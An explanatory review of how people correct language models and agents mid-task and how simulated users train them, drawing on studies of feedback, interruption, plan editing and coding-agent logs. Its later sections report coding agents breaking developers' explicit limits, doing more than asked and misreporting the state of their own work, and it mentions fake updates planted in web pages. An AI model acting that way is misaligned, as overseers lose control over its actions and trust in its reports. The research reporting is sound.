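# Correcting Language Models While They Work, and Training Them with Simulated Users

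## What it means to correct a model while it works

In human-in-the-loop correction, a person changes, criticises, redirects or stops a language model's output while the task is still under way, and the model continues from there. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Many also work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. A person might edit a draft, object to an answer or halt an agent partway. Researchers mostly train models to respond well to corrections by using simulated users, which are programs that play the user's role, because practice with real people is slow and expensive.

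Suppose a transport officer in a small town asks a language model for a report on replacing the town's diesel buses with electric ones. The first draft compares purchase prices, but the town leases its buses, which the officer never mentioned because everyone in the office knows it. The officer writes back that the comparison should use monthly lease payments, and the model writes a second draft that does.

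The officer's *intent*, meaning what the user wants from the interaction, included the leases from the start, but the request conveyed only part of it. The model's output, the first draft, revealed the missing part. The officer then needed a channel for feedback, which here was a chat window. Other products let the user edit the text directly or press a stop button. The model's next output shows whether the correction had any effect. It may have had little, because *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found research agents unreliable at revising a report over several turns.

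A *turn* is one message from the user or one response from the model. The officer's second message is *pushback*, a user message that corrects or rejects what the model has just done, or reports a failure in it. If the officer had stopped the model before it finished its turn, that would have been an *interruption*.

### Changing the output and changing the model

The officer's correction changes the draft but not the model, so an officer in another town who sends the same request the next morning may well get purchase prices again. In contrast, developers use the feedback they collect for training to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs), and every later user gets the altered model.

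The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), on human feedback in text generation, supplies a notation for this. A model with parameters $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into an output $M_\theta(x)$, and a person's feedback is a function $h$ of the input and the output. If $h$ returns a score, training looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,h(x, M_\theta(x))\,],$$

the parameters whose outputs earn the highest average score over the range of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. During a correction $\theta$ stays fixed. The first output $y_1$ and the feedback $f$ join the input, and the model produces $y_2 = M_\theta(x, y_1, f)$.

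In either use, feedback can be a score, a ranking of several outputs, an edit, or a criticism in words. The survey points out that scores and rankings are easy to collect and to train on but carry little detail. A correction in the middle of a task depends almost entirely on detail, so a score of 0.7 out of 1, for example, would have given the model no hint about the leases.

Many researchers use "human-in-the-loop" for both correcting a model while it works and training it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, count a person as in the loop during training as well as during use. They also note that a user correcting a model through conversation may need many attempts to get the desired result, because the model does not adapt to the user.

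One message can serve both purposes, since the assistant's developer may store the officer's complaint and train on it months later. *Bridging the Gap* cites a 2019 chatbot whose developers used what people wrote to it after deployment as targets for further training. However, a useful correction is not always a good training example. "We lease our buses" fixes this draft, but a developer who trained on it carelessly would get a model that writes about leases to towns that own their fleets.

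### Correction as a form of oversight

*Oversight* is the ability of people to notice when a system goes wrong and to change what it does. The officer's correction is a small example, because the officer could see the mistaken assumption in the draft and act on it through the chat.

One-shot generation turns a single request into a single finished product, so neither step can happen until the work is over. In *Interactive Text Generation*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) argue that requests for open-ended work usually leave out so much that a model can hardly meet the user's needs without more information. They write that most research on generation still expects the model "to get everything right" with no input from a user who might be willing to help. The user of a one-shot system can accept the result, repair it by hand, or start again.

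The longer a run takes, the more time a user loses by starting again. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) gathered the views of people who use deep research tools, which search the web at length and return a long report with citations. Most of these tools don't let the user intervene during a run, so participants had to wait until it finished to comment, and the comment then started another long run. They wanted to be able to pause the research, change its priorities or add a requirement midway.

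A wrong assumption in a report wastes time, but an agent that sends messages or deletes files can do things that nobody can undo, so being able to correct it becomes a matter of safety. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls that allow this. Another principle is that humans should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky an action is and how easy it is to undo. Similarly, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop any system the Act classes as high-risk and "disregard, override or reverse the output".

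A stop button doesn't help if nobody notices the error. The Singapore report describes approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without scrutiny and miss errors they could have stopped. Both Anthropic and Perplexity have named this as a core vulnerability of agents that ask permission.

### How a model learns to respond to corrections

A *policy* is the rule that maps what has happened so far to the next output. In a conversation, the language model is the policy. It takes in the request, the earlier drafts and the user's comments, and produces the next response. Training the model changes the policy.

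*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy what an expert would do in each situation. Someone or something has to supply the right next output, such as the draft a good editor would have written after the officer's complaint. Faltings and colleagues trained text-editing models this way.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no such examples. The policy receives a numerical reward for each output or sequence of outputs it tries, and training makes those that earned more reward more likely. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that a flight-booking system can learn to complete bookings quickly from only a small penalty for every action and a large reward for a completed booking, without instructions on how to reach one.

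A report on buses has no such moment of completion for a program to detect. For open-ended work, developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for instance, combined an LLM judge with human evaluation to grade the clarifying questions that research tools ask before they begin, and found that better questions correlated with better final reports. (A stronger tool may simply do both well. The officer could also have answered only the questions that the tool asked.) When a judge supplies the reward in training, anything missing from its criteria has no direct influence on what the policy learns.

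Learning to take corrections requires live interaction rather than recorded conversations. Once the model in training writes a different draft from the recorded one, the next user message in the recording still responds to the old draft. Schatzmann and colleagues add that copying recorded dialogues teaches the strategy the old system used most often, which may not be the best one, and that the best strategy may not appear in the recordings at all. There are also far too few recordings to cover the possible states of a dialogue. They cite a system with about $10^{87}$ possible states, at a time when the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues.

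### Why a program takes the person's place

A *simulated user* is a program that acts as the person in an interaction, for training or testing a model. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, aim for a program that can simulate every action a specific user may take when attempting a specific task on a specific system. A simulated user is thus also a policy, which maps the task, the user's traits and the history of the interaction to the user's next action.

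The main reasons for using a simulated user are cost and speed. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues ran a system for finding bars, hotels and restaurants through 60,000 simulated dialogues, then tested it with people in 160 dialogues. Simulation also spares people from talking to half-trained models. The system started training with a random policy, so real users in the early dialogues would have been talking to a system that chose its actions by chance.

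Balog and Zhai stress that simulated users make tests repeatable. A developer can present the same user with the same intent to two versions of a model, then change one trait, such as patience, and repeat the comparison. A real person would know more by the second conversation. Simulation also helps where real data are scarce or private. Faltings and colleagues add that what a model learns from real users may be specific to the design of the interface they used.

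In a typical set-up, the simulated user has the intent and the model in training does not, which reproduces the officer's position. Developers create simulated users in several ways, and two matter most today. A *role-played simulator* is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user. A *learned simulator* is a model trained on what real users wrote.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* includes the instructions for a simulated user that comments on research reports. The simulator receives the original query, the evaluation rules on which the report scored badly and an evaluator's explanation of each score, and is told to turn them into natural, conversational feedback, with one or two sentences on each point. This is a convenient way to test whether an agent can revise, but the simulator is unusually well informed for a user because it starts with a list of faults, whereas the officer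 had to find the fault in the draft.

Such differences make up the *sim-to-real gap* between how something behaves in simulation and how it behaves with real people. The gap can be in the simulated user, which may write or react unlike a person, as well as in the model trained with it, which may do well in simulation but worse in use.

### Simulated users before language models

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems ran into most of this twenty years ago. These systems let a caller book a flight or find a restaurant by voice. Their central component, the dialogue manager, decided what to ask, what to confirm and when to finish. Experts wrote its rules by hand and tried a few variants on people, which was slow and often gave results that were hard to interpret. Beginning with Eckert and colleagues in 1997 and Levin and colleagues in 2000, some groups replaced the caller with a statistical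 model. In the method that Schatzmann and colleagues describe in their survey, a user model first learns from recorded dialogues how callers respond to each kind of system action. The dialogue manager then learns by RL against the user model, for as many dialogues as it needs.

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, gave an early warning about the sim-to-real gap in 2005. They trained three user models on recordings of people booking travel, then trained a flight-booking policy against each one. The crudest user model predicted the caller's response from the system's last action alone, without representing what the caller wanted. The policy trained against it scored 129.9 points when tested on the same user model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system, but only 62.9 when tested on a user model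 with a simple goal and memory. Policies trained against the two better user models still performed well when tested on the crude one. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that the usual practice of training and testing on the same simulated user was open to serious doubt. Even their stricter test used another simulated user rather than real callers.

Two years later, Schatzmann and colleagues tested the venue-finding system that had trained on 60,000 dialogues with real people. Its simulated user had a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and an *agenda*, a stack of things still to communicate with the most urgent on top. In the paper's sample dialogue, the system mishears the request as one for a wine bar and asks about the price range. Because this conflicts with the goal, a rule puts a denial on top of the stack, and the simulated user pushes back with "No, beer please!"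 before answering the question about price. The reward was 20 points for success minus one for every turn. With 40 human subjects and a speech recogniser that got about 30% of the words wrong, the trained system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%). That is good evidence that a hand-built simulated user can prepare a system for real users when the task is small and success is easy to define. However, the paper gives no result for a hand-written policy on the same tasks, and Schatzmann and colleagues caution that the learned policy is not necessarily the best available.

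Neural networks later replaced parts of these simulators, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) recounts, and most recent work instructs an assistant model to play a user. The paper instead trains simulators to follow a given intent. With language models, a simulated user no longer has to choose from a short menu of actions and can object to a draft in any words. Balog and Zhai note that such simulators are prone to inventing behaviour, and that developers find it hard to keep them within the limits of human thinking.

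## The points at which a person can step in, and what the model does with the correction

Suppose the transport officer hands the bus report to an agent that plans its work, searches the web, writes the draft and can send email. The officer could supply the missing fact about the leases by editing the draft, criticising it, interrupting the agent while it works, changing its plan before it starts, or refusing one of its actions. These options differ in how much the officer can see at that moment and how much of the correction reaches the model.

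### Editing the draft

The officer sees the finished report and overwrites the purchase prices in the cost table with monthly lease payments. The edited draft $y_1'$ replaces the original, and the model continues from it with $y_2 = M_\theta(x, y_1')$. An edit shows exactly what the table should contain, and the officer doesn't have to explain anything.

However, the model doesn't receive the reason for the edit. The officer may have changed the numbers to reflect leasing, which also changes the payback calculation three pages later, or may just prefer monthly figures. The new numbers would look the same in either case. If the program passes on only the edited version, the model cannot tell which words are the officer's and may overwrite them in the next revision. Passing on both versions avoids that but leaves the old numbers in the model's input.

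Old content in the input can reappear in a model's answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, studied tasks that models normally solved but failed when a simulated user replaced one of the requirements. In 31% of these failures, the final answer still contained the old requirement. The simulated user announced the change in a message, so this is only indirect evidence about edits.

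### Criticising the draft in words

The officer sees the same draft but writes, "We lease our buses, so please compare monthly payments." The model receives the request, its draft and the comment, and writes a new version. Because the comment gives the reason, the model can also correct pages that the officer has not read closely. It still has to work out which passages the comment affects and change them without damaging the rest.

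A revision can fail because the comment was poor or because the model made poor use of a good one. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the second problem by making the comments almost ideal. A solver model answered a question. If it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and sometimes a worked solution, but without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its input. All the feedback came from models. The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions and trivia.

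Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the *target accuracy*, the score a model would reach if it made full use of every comment. Even the best solvers finished 15–25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. In 63–100% of them, depending on the task and the version of Claude, the comments were clear and accurate but the solver had failed to use them. The 100% figure is for AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so it is based on a handful of errors. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's classification 96% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. Discarding answers the solver had already tried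 helped but did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, so the cause remains unknown.

*InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models with feedback from a person and from models, mostly on questions that combine text and images. In the automated part, ten open models received one comment on each question they had got wrong, provided that the commenting model (GPT-4o, a Gemini 1.5 model or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had answered it correctly. The correction rate, the share of a model's errors that it corrected after feedback, was below 50% in most cases. On a set of visual mathematics problems, LLaVA-OneVision-7B corrected 36.2% of its errors with explanations from GPT-4o, compared with 18.0% when it was told only that it was wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B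 corrected more of its errors without explanations (72.2%) than with them (66.8%).

For the human part, one trained person gave feedback to four commercial models on 120 tasks. The first comment was a short hint, the second was a fuller explanation, and the third included the correct answer.

| Model | Correct before any feedback | Errors corrected after the hint | Errors corrected after the explanation | Errors corrected only after the answer |
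|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 41.9% | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 46.7% | 39.1% | 18.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.3% | 37.1% | 30.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 37.0% | 19.8% | 43.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude corrected about 68% of their errors over the two rounds, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, and o1 and Gemini corrected less. Most of the questions had four options, so a model that ignored the comments and guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct a third of its errors in the first round and another third in the second. The comparison is rough because not every question had four options, but Zhao and colleagues also saw o1 arrive at answers by elimination.

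Comments from ordinary users can help too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real chat logs and had models revise the criticised answers with and without them. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. An LLM judged whether each issue was resolved, but its agreement with human labels on these logs was low (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Feedback also helped on answers with deliberately planted errors, where the judge agreed with people much better (a kappa of 0.81).

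Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they would have excluded the officer's comment about leases.

### When requirements arrive one message at a time

The comment about leases points out an error and also adds a requirement that the request left out. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a user supplies requirements gradually. They took 600 complete instructions and split each into *shards*, short messages that each contain one piece of the information. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. The split version opens with only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

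GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models this way, on tasks that included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. For comparison, they gave each model the same information in a single message. In total, they simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

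Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces ("shards") over several messages than when they received it all at once. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100. The wording of the shards explains little of the drop, because models that received all the shards in a single message kept 95% of their original performance.

Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times, which let them separate what a model can do from how consistently it does it. If $S$ is the set of scores from the repeated runs of one instruction,

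$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude $A$ is close to the best result and unreliability $U$ is the distance between good and bad runs. Moving from one message to several lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but the same instruction could lead to very different scores.

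One cause was that models answered too early. They filled gaps in the request with assumptions, much as the first bus report assumed purchases, and then relied on those early answers when the missing information arrived. Restating all the requirements in a last message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 across four tasks. It scored 90.9 when given the same list without the earlier conversation, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered the score even when the model had every requirement. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the researchers advise users whose conversation goes wrong to ask for a summary of their requests and start a new chat with that summary.

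Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder reports that when Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *TurnWise* (2026) also found GPT-5 Chat weaker over several turns than in a single one. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do the task but misread what the user wants. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fits that view. It used Llama-3.1-8B's own single-turn behaviour as the example for training its final answers, which raised the model's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

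The simulated user in Laban and Hayashi's experiment never changes its mind. Chen and colleagues added changes of mind in September 2026, testing eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In one version of each task, the simulated user proposed a change and then accepted it. In another, it proposed the same change but then rejected it, so the original requirement still applied. A third version had two harmless clarifications instead. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the full task was given in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several turns. It fell further to 51.0% with the clarifications, 49.9% with the accepted change and 47.4% with the rejected one.

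So most of the loss came from spreading the task over several messages. An accepted change lowered accuracy by only about one point more than the same amount of harmless talk. Rejected changes lowered it further, and the rejected content appeared in 60% of the new errors. After four rejected proposals in one conversation, accuracy was about 21 points lower than with none. For example, if an officer suggests hydrogen buses and then drops the idea, the model may still include them in the next draft.

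GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash were exceptions in programming, where they stayed at or above 85% in all the multi-turn versions of the tasks, but they did not do so on databases, tool use or mathematics. Chen and colleagues used only short tasks with checkable answers. The task closest to the officer's report is one that Laban and Hayashi included, in which models summarised about twenty documents with citations and an LLM judge scored the result. GPT-4.1's score on that task fell from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100 when the requirements arrived gradually.

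### Interrupting the model while it works

Partway through the run, the officer notices that the agent is collecting purchase prices and stops it. Depending on the product, the officer might see a list of searches, the web page the agent has open, or the *reasoning trace*, which is the text a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The model receives the correction along with its unfinished work, so it can keep what is still useful, such as the route lengths it has already found.

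A program can fairly easily add a message between two steps of an agent's work, but interrupting a single long stretch of reasoning is harder. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, note that some software for running open models works around this by inserting a new user message or by discarding the reasoning trace and starting again. Companies' developer interfaces for their closed models did not support interruption mid-reasoning, so Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on open ones.

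They first let a model solve a problem without interruption and recorded the length of its trace. Then they cut the trace at a fraction $X$ of that length (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9), inserted an interruption $i$ and let the model continue:

$$M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a').$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $r_{:X}$ the trace up to the cut, $r'_{X:}$ the reasoning after it and $a'$ the new answer. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, accuracy as a function of the cut point is

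$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i].$$

The interruption could be a hard stop, after which the model had to answer immediately, a request to hurry, or an update that changed the problem. For the updates, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to alter existing problems and write corrections that restored the originals, then checked every case by hand. In one example, the model starts with a triangle that has two sides of 10 units and is told partway through that they should be 8. Models given the altered problems without the updates almost never gave the original answers, so they were probably not recalling those answers from training.

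The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They worked on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

With a hard stop, accuracy mostly rose with $X$, since a later cut left more finished reasoning to draw on. However, after early cuts on difficult problems, the models sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become up to ten times its normal length. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. In programming tasks, the leaked reasoning often appeared as comments in the code.

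Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on AIME and LiveCodeBench they cut accuracy by up to 30%. Much of the loss came from what Wu and colleagues call *panic*, in which the model ends its reasoning almost immediately (after using less than 1% of the space it has left) and gives a wrong answer. In one case GPT-OSS was working out the chance of a lottery's grand prize given that a ticket had won something. It had already counted 115 winning draws, so the chance was 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, it answered 1 in 105. GPT-OSS-20B was the most prone to panic of the three main models, especially when the request came early:

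| Point of interruption ($X$) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic rate on AIME | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Panic rate on LiveCodeBench | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

A larger model did not solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version, at 52.8% against 30.7%.

Updates most closely match the officer's correction, and accuracy after an update generally fell as $X$ rose. Late updates lowered it by up to 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates at $X = 0.3$ to *self-doubt*, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the original problem. This happened even though the model had instructions to expect updates. GPT-OSS rarely showed self-doubt.

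Wu and colleagues inserted a few sentences in the model's voice after the update, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3 in particular remained fragile. With these sentences, continuing from the interrupted trace usually took less computation than starting again.

The inserted sentences don't verify anything, though. Some suspicion of unexpected text is reasonable in an agent that reads web pages, because a page could contain a fake update. A product using this method would need to ensure that only the real user's messages carry this endorsement.

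The experiment used single interruptions at preset points in mathematics and programming tasks, so its results don't show what would happen if someone interrupted a model halfway through writing a bus report. Wu and colleagues also tried to imitate the set-up with a closed model, GPT-5.4 Mini, by switching off its internal reasoning and having it write its working in the answer. The same three failures appeared, but this is weak evidence about how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

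### Editing the plan before it runs

Before the agent starts, the officer could see a plan: find the price of diesel and electric buses, estimate running costs, compare the totals, and write the report. Changing "price" to "monthly lease payment" in the first step takes a few seconds and can prevent a wasted run.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research system from Microsoft in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents to browse the web, run code and handle files. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then shows the user a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.

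The user and the agents work from the same list, so the user's edits directly change the plan the agents follow. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which can express more complicated procedures, but most users would find those harder to read and change. However, a plain list can leave out the agent's assumptions. A step that reads only "compare the costs" doesn't show the officer that the agent will assume purchases. In the original example, the finished draft brought the leases to the officer's attention, and a plan gives the officer far less to react to.

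An agent can also depart from an accepted plan or run into something the plan doesn't cover, so Magentic-UI shows each action under the step it belongs to and lets the user pause at any time. The user can then send a clarification, adjust the remaining steps or take over the agent's web browser. The officer could, for instance, open a leasing company's site, select the right type of bus and hand the browser back. While the user is in control, the interface prompts them to tell the agent about any changes, because the agent may otherwise keep working from an outdated view of the page.

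Other tools offered parts of this when Mozannar and colleagues wrote in July 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research asked clarifying questions before it began, GitHub's Copilot Workspace let users edit its plans, and CowPilot, a browser extension, let them pause and resume a web agent. In *InterDeepResearch*, users of research tools wanted much the same controls.

### Approving or refusing a single action

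Suppose the agent is about to email a bus manufacturer in the officer's name to request a purchase quote. A product with action approval pauses and shows the officer the proposed email. The agent sends it if the officer approves, but has to find another way to continue if the officer refuses.

Refusing the email keeps it from reaching the manufacturer, but is a poor way to explain what was wrong. The officer's objection could be to the manufacturer, the wording or the whole idea of buying, so the model may well write to a second manufacturer. Jiang and colleagues tested a similarly bare signal when they told solvers only that an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with full explanations, 26.7 points more than with that message alone. A box for a reason next to the refuse button would let the officer add criticism in words.

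Approvals also take up the user's attention, and approval fatigue makes each one less reliable. Magentic-UI reserves approval for high-stakes actions. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee is booking a shuttle. The agent browses and fills in the form, but calls on the employee to enter the payment details and approve the booking. The system can also run several tasks at once, but Mozannar and colleagues say this is limited mainly by people's ability to oversee all the agents.

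The agent can also stop to ask for help. The Orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team. It has a written description of when to call on them, which is only for clarification or help and only after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues based that description on informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone.

Mozannar and colleagues measured what Magentic-UI can complete alone on benchmarks of web and assistant tasks (WebVoyager, GAIA, AssistantBench and WebGames). They also tested it with simulated users on GAIA, ran qualitative studies with real users, and ran targeted tests of safety and security. They suggest that experiments with simulated users could also help tune how readily the agent asks for help. For the result to apply to real users, the simulated user would have to treat interruptions as about as disruptive as real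 users find them.

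## How real people correct models

Most of the large records of people correcting language models come from programming. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and logs the whole session, and some developers publish their logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, recorded between January and September 2026. These users had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each conversation alongside the code it led to. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, and the correction rates below are for Claude Code alone.

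Baumann and colleagues count a user's message and the agent's response to it as one turn. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, so they did one or the other in 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. In one session, a user asked for a change to the project's README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

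These users adopted a new tool early and agreed to make their work public, so they may not be typical. Entire.io's own project supplied about 16% of the sessions, and companies' private code is absent. If a user gives up on the agent's work entirely, the tool doesn't save the session, so many of the worst failures are probably missing.

### What counts as pushback

Interruptions are marked in the log, but identifying pushback takes some interpretation. Baumann and colleagues had an LLM judge, Qwen3.5-9B, read the conversation up to each message and classify the message as a correction ("you changed the wrong file"), a rejection ("undo that"), a failure report ("it's still crashing") or no pushback.

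To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 90 messages independently. They chose the same category for 80 of them (a kappa of 0.83) and agreed on whether there was any pushback for 85. They then settled on labels for 100 messages. The judge matched the exact category for 67% of these and the presence or absence of pushback for 79%. GPT-5.4 reached 83% on the presence or absence of pushback but would have cost far more to run on such long transcripts.

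A judge that gets a fifth of its labels wrong can still estimate the overall share of pushback well if its mistakes cancel out. If they all went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

The 46% is not an error rate either, because the judge's instructions count a change of requirements partway through a task as a correction. If a user says "actually, let's do X instead", that counts as pushback even when the agent has done exactly what the user asked.

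Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a stricter definition and found a much lower rate. They looked for breakdowns between developer and agent that became visible when the developer objected. Their 20,574 sessions included 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat. An LLM extracted possible episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half of them for lack of evidence. That left 0.051 episodes per user turn in command-line tools such as Claude Code, and 0.132 in code editors with a built-in agent. Much of the difference between 5% and 46% probably comes from the definitions, although one episode can involve several messages of pushback and the two samples only partly overlap.

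### What people correct

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what had gone wrong in each of 16,118 episodes. An episode could have more than one label.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% |
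| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |

The transport officer's complaint about leases would belong in the second row. In 44% of those episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. For example, one agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled when the developer wanted separate pages. But in the largest category, the developer had already stated the requirement. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

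Developers describe their own corrections in similar terms. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

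Changes of mind seem to be much rarer. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and make precise corrections to how the agent pursues it, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" alter the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers made up 39.2% of the sessions analysed, according to the project's website, SWE-chat's *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026). Mind changers made up 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. These labels are rough, since GPT-5.4 matched the human ones only 69% of the time. They also describe sessions better than they describe users, because the same user often fell into different types in different sessions.

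Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in the log for only 9.3% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91% came after the developer pushed back, and in only 3% did the agent correct itself. These figures overstate how much agents depend on correction, because an episode entered the data only if the developer objected. Mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained were left out.

The number of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, although some of the fall may reflect a shift towards command-line tools, where the rate was lower. Cases where the model broke instructions or misreported its work made up a growing share of episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than staying within a developer's limits or reporting honestly, because tests can check the code.

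### When people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product by default asked users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

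Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it starts and has little need to interrupt, while someone who has stopped doing so has to watch for problems. This is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

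Many interruptions aren't corrections. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or were changing their requirements (5%).

People object to plans far more often than to single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of plans. Similarly, in the SWE-chat logs, the step where Claude Code presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Some of these interruptions may just be rejected plans, since the agent waits for approval at that point.

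A plan is easier to judge than a long series of commands, and it covers the decisions users tend to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the main decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and infer who made each one. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

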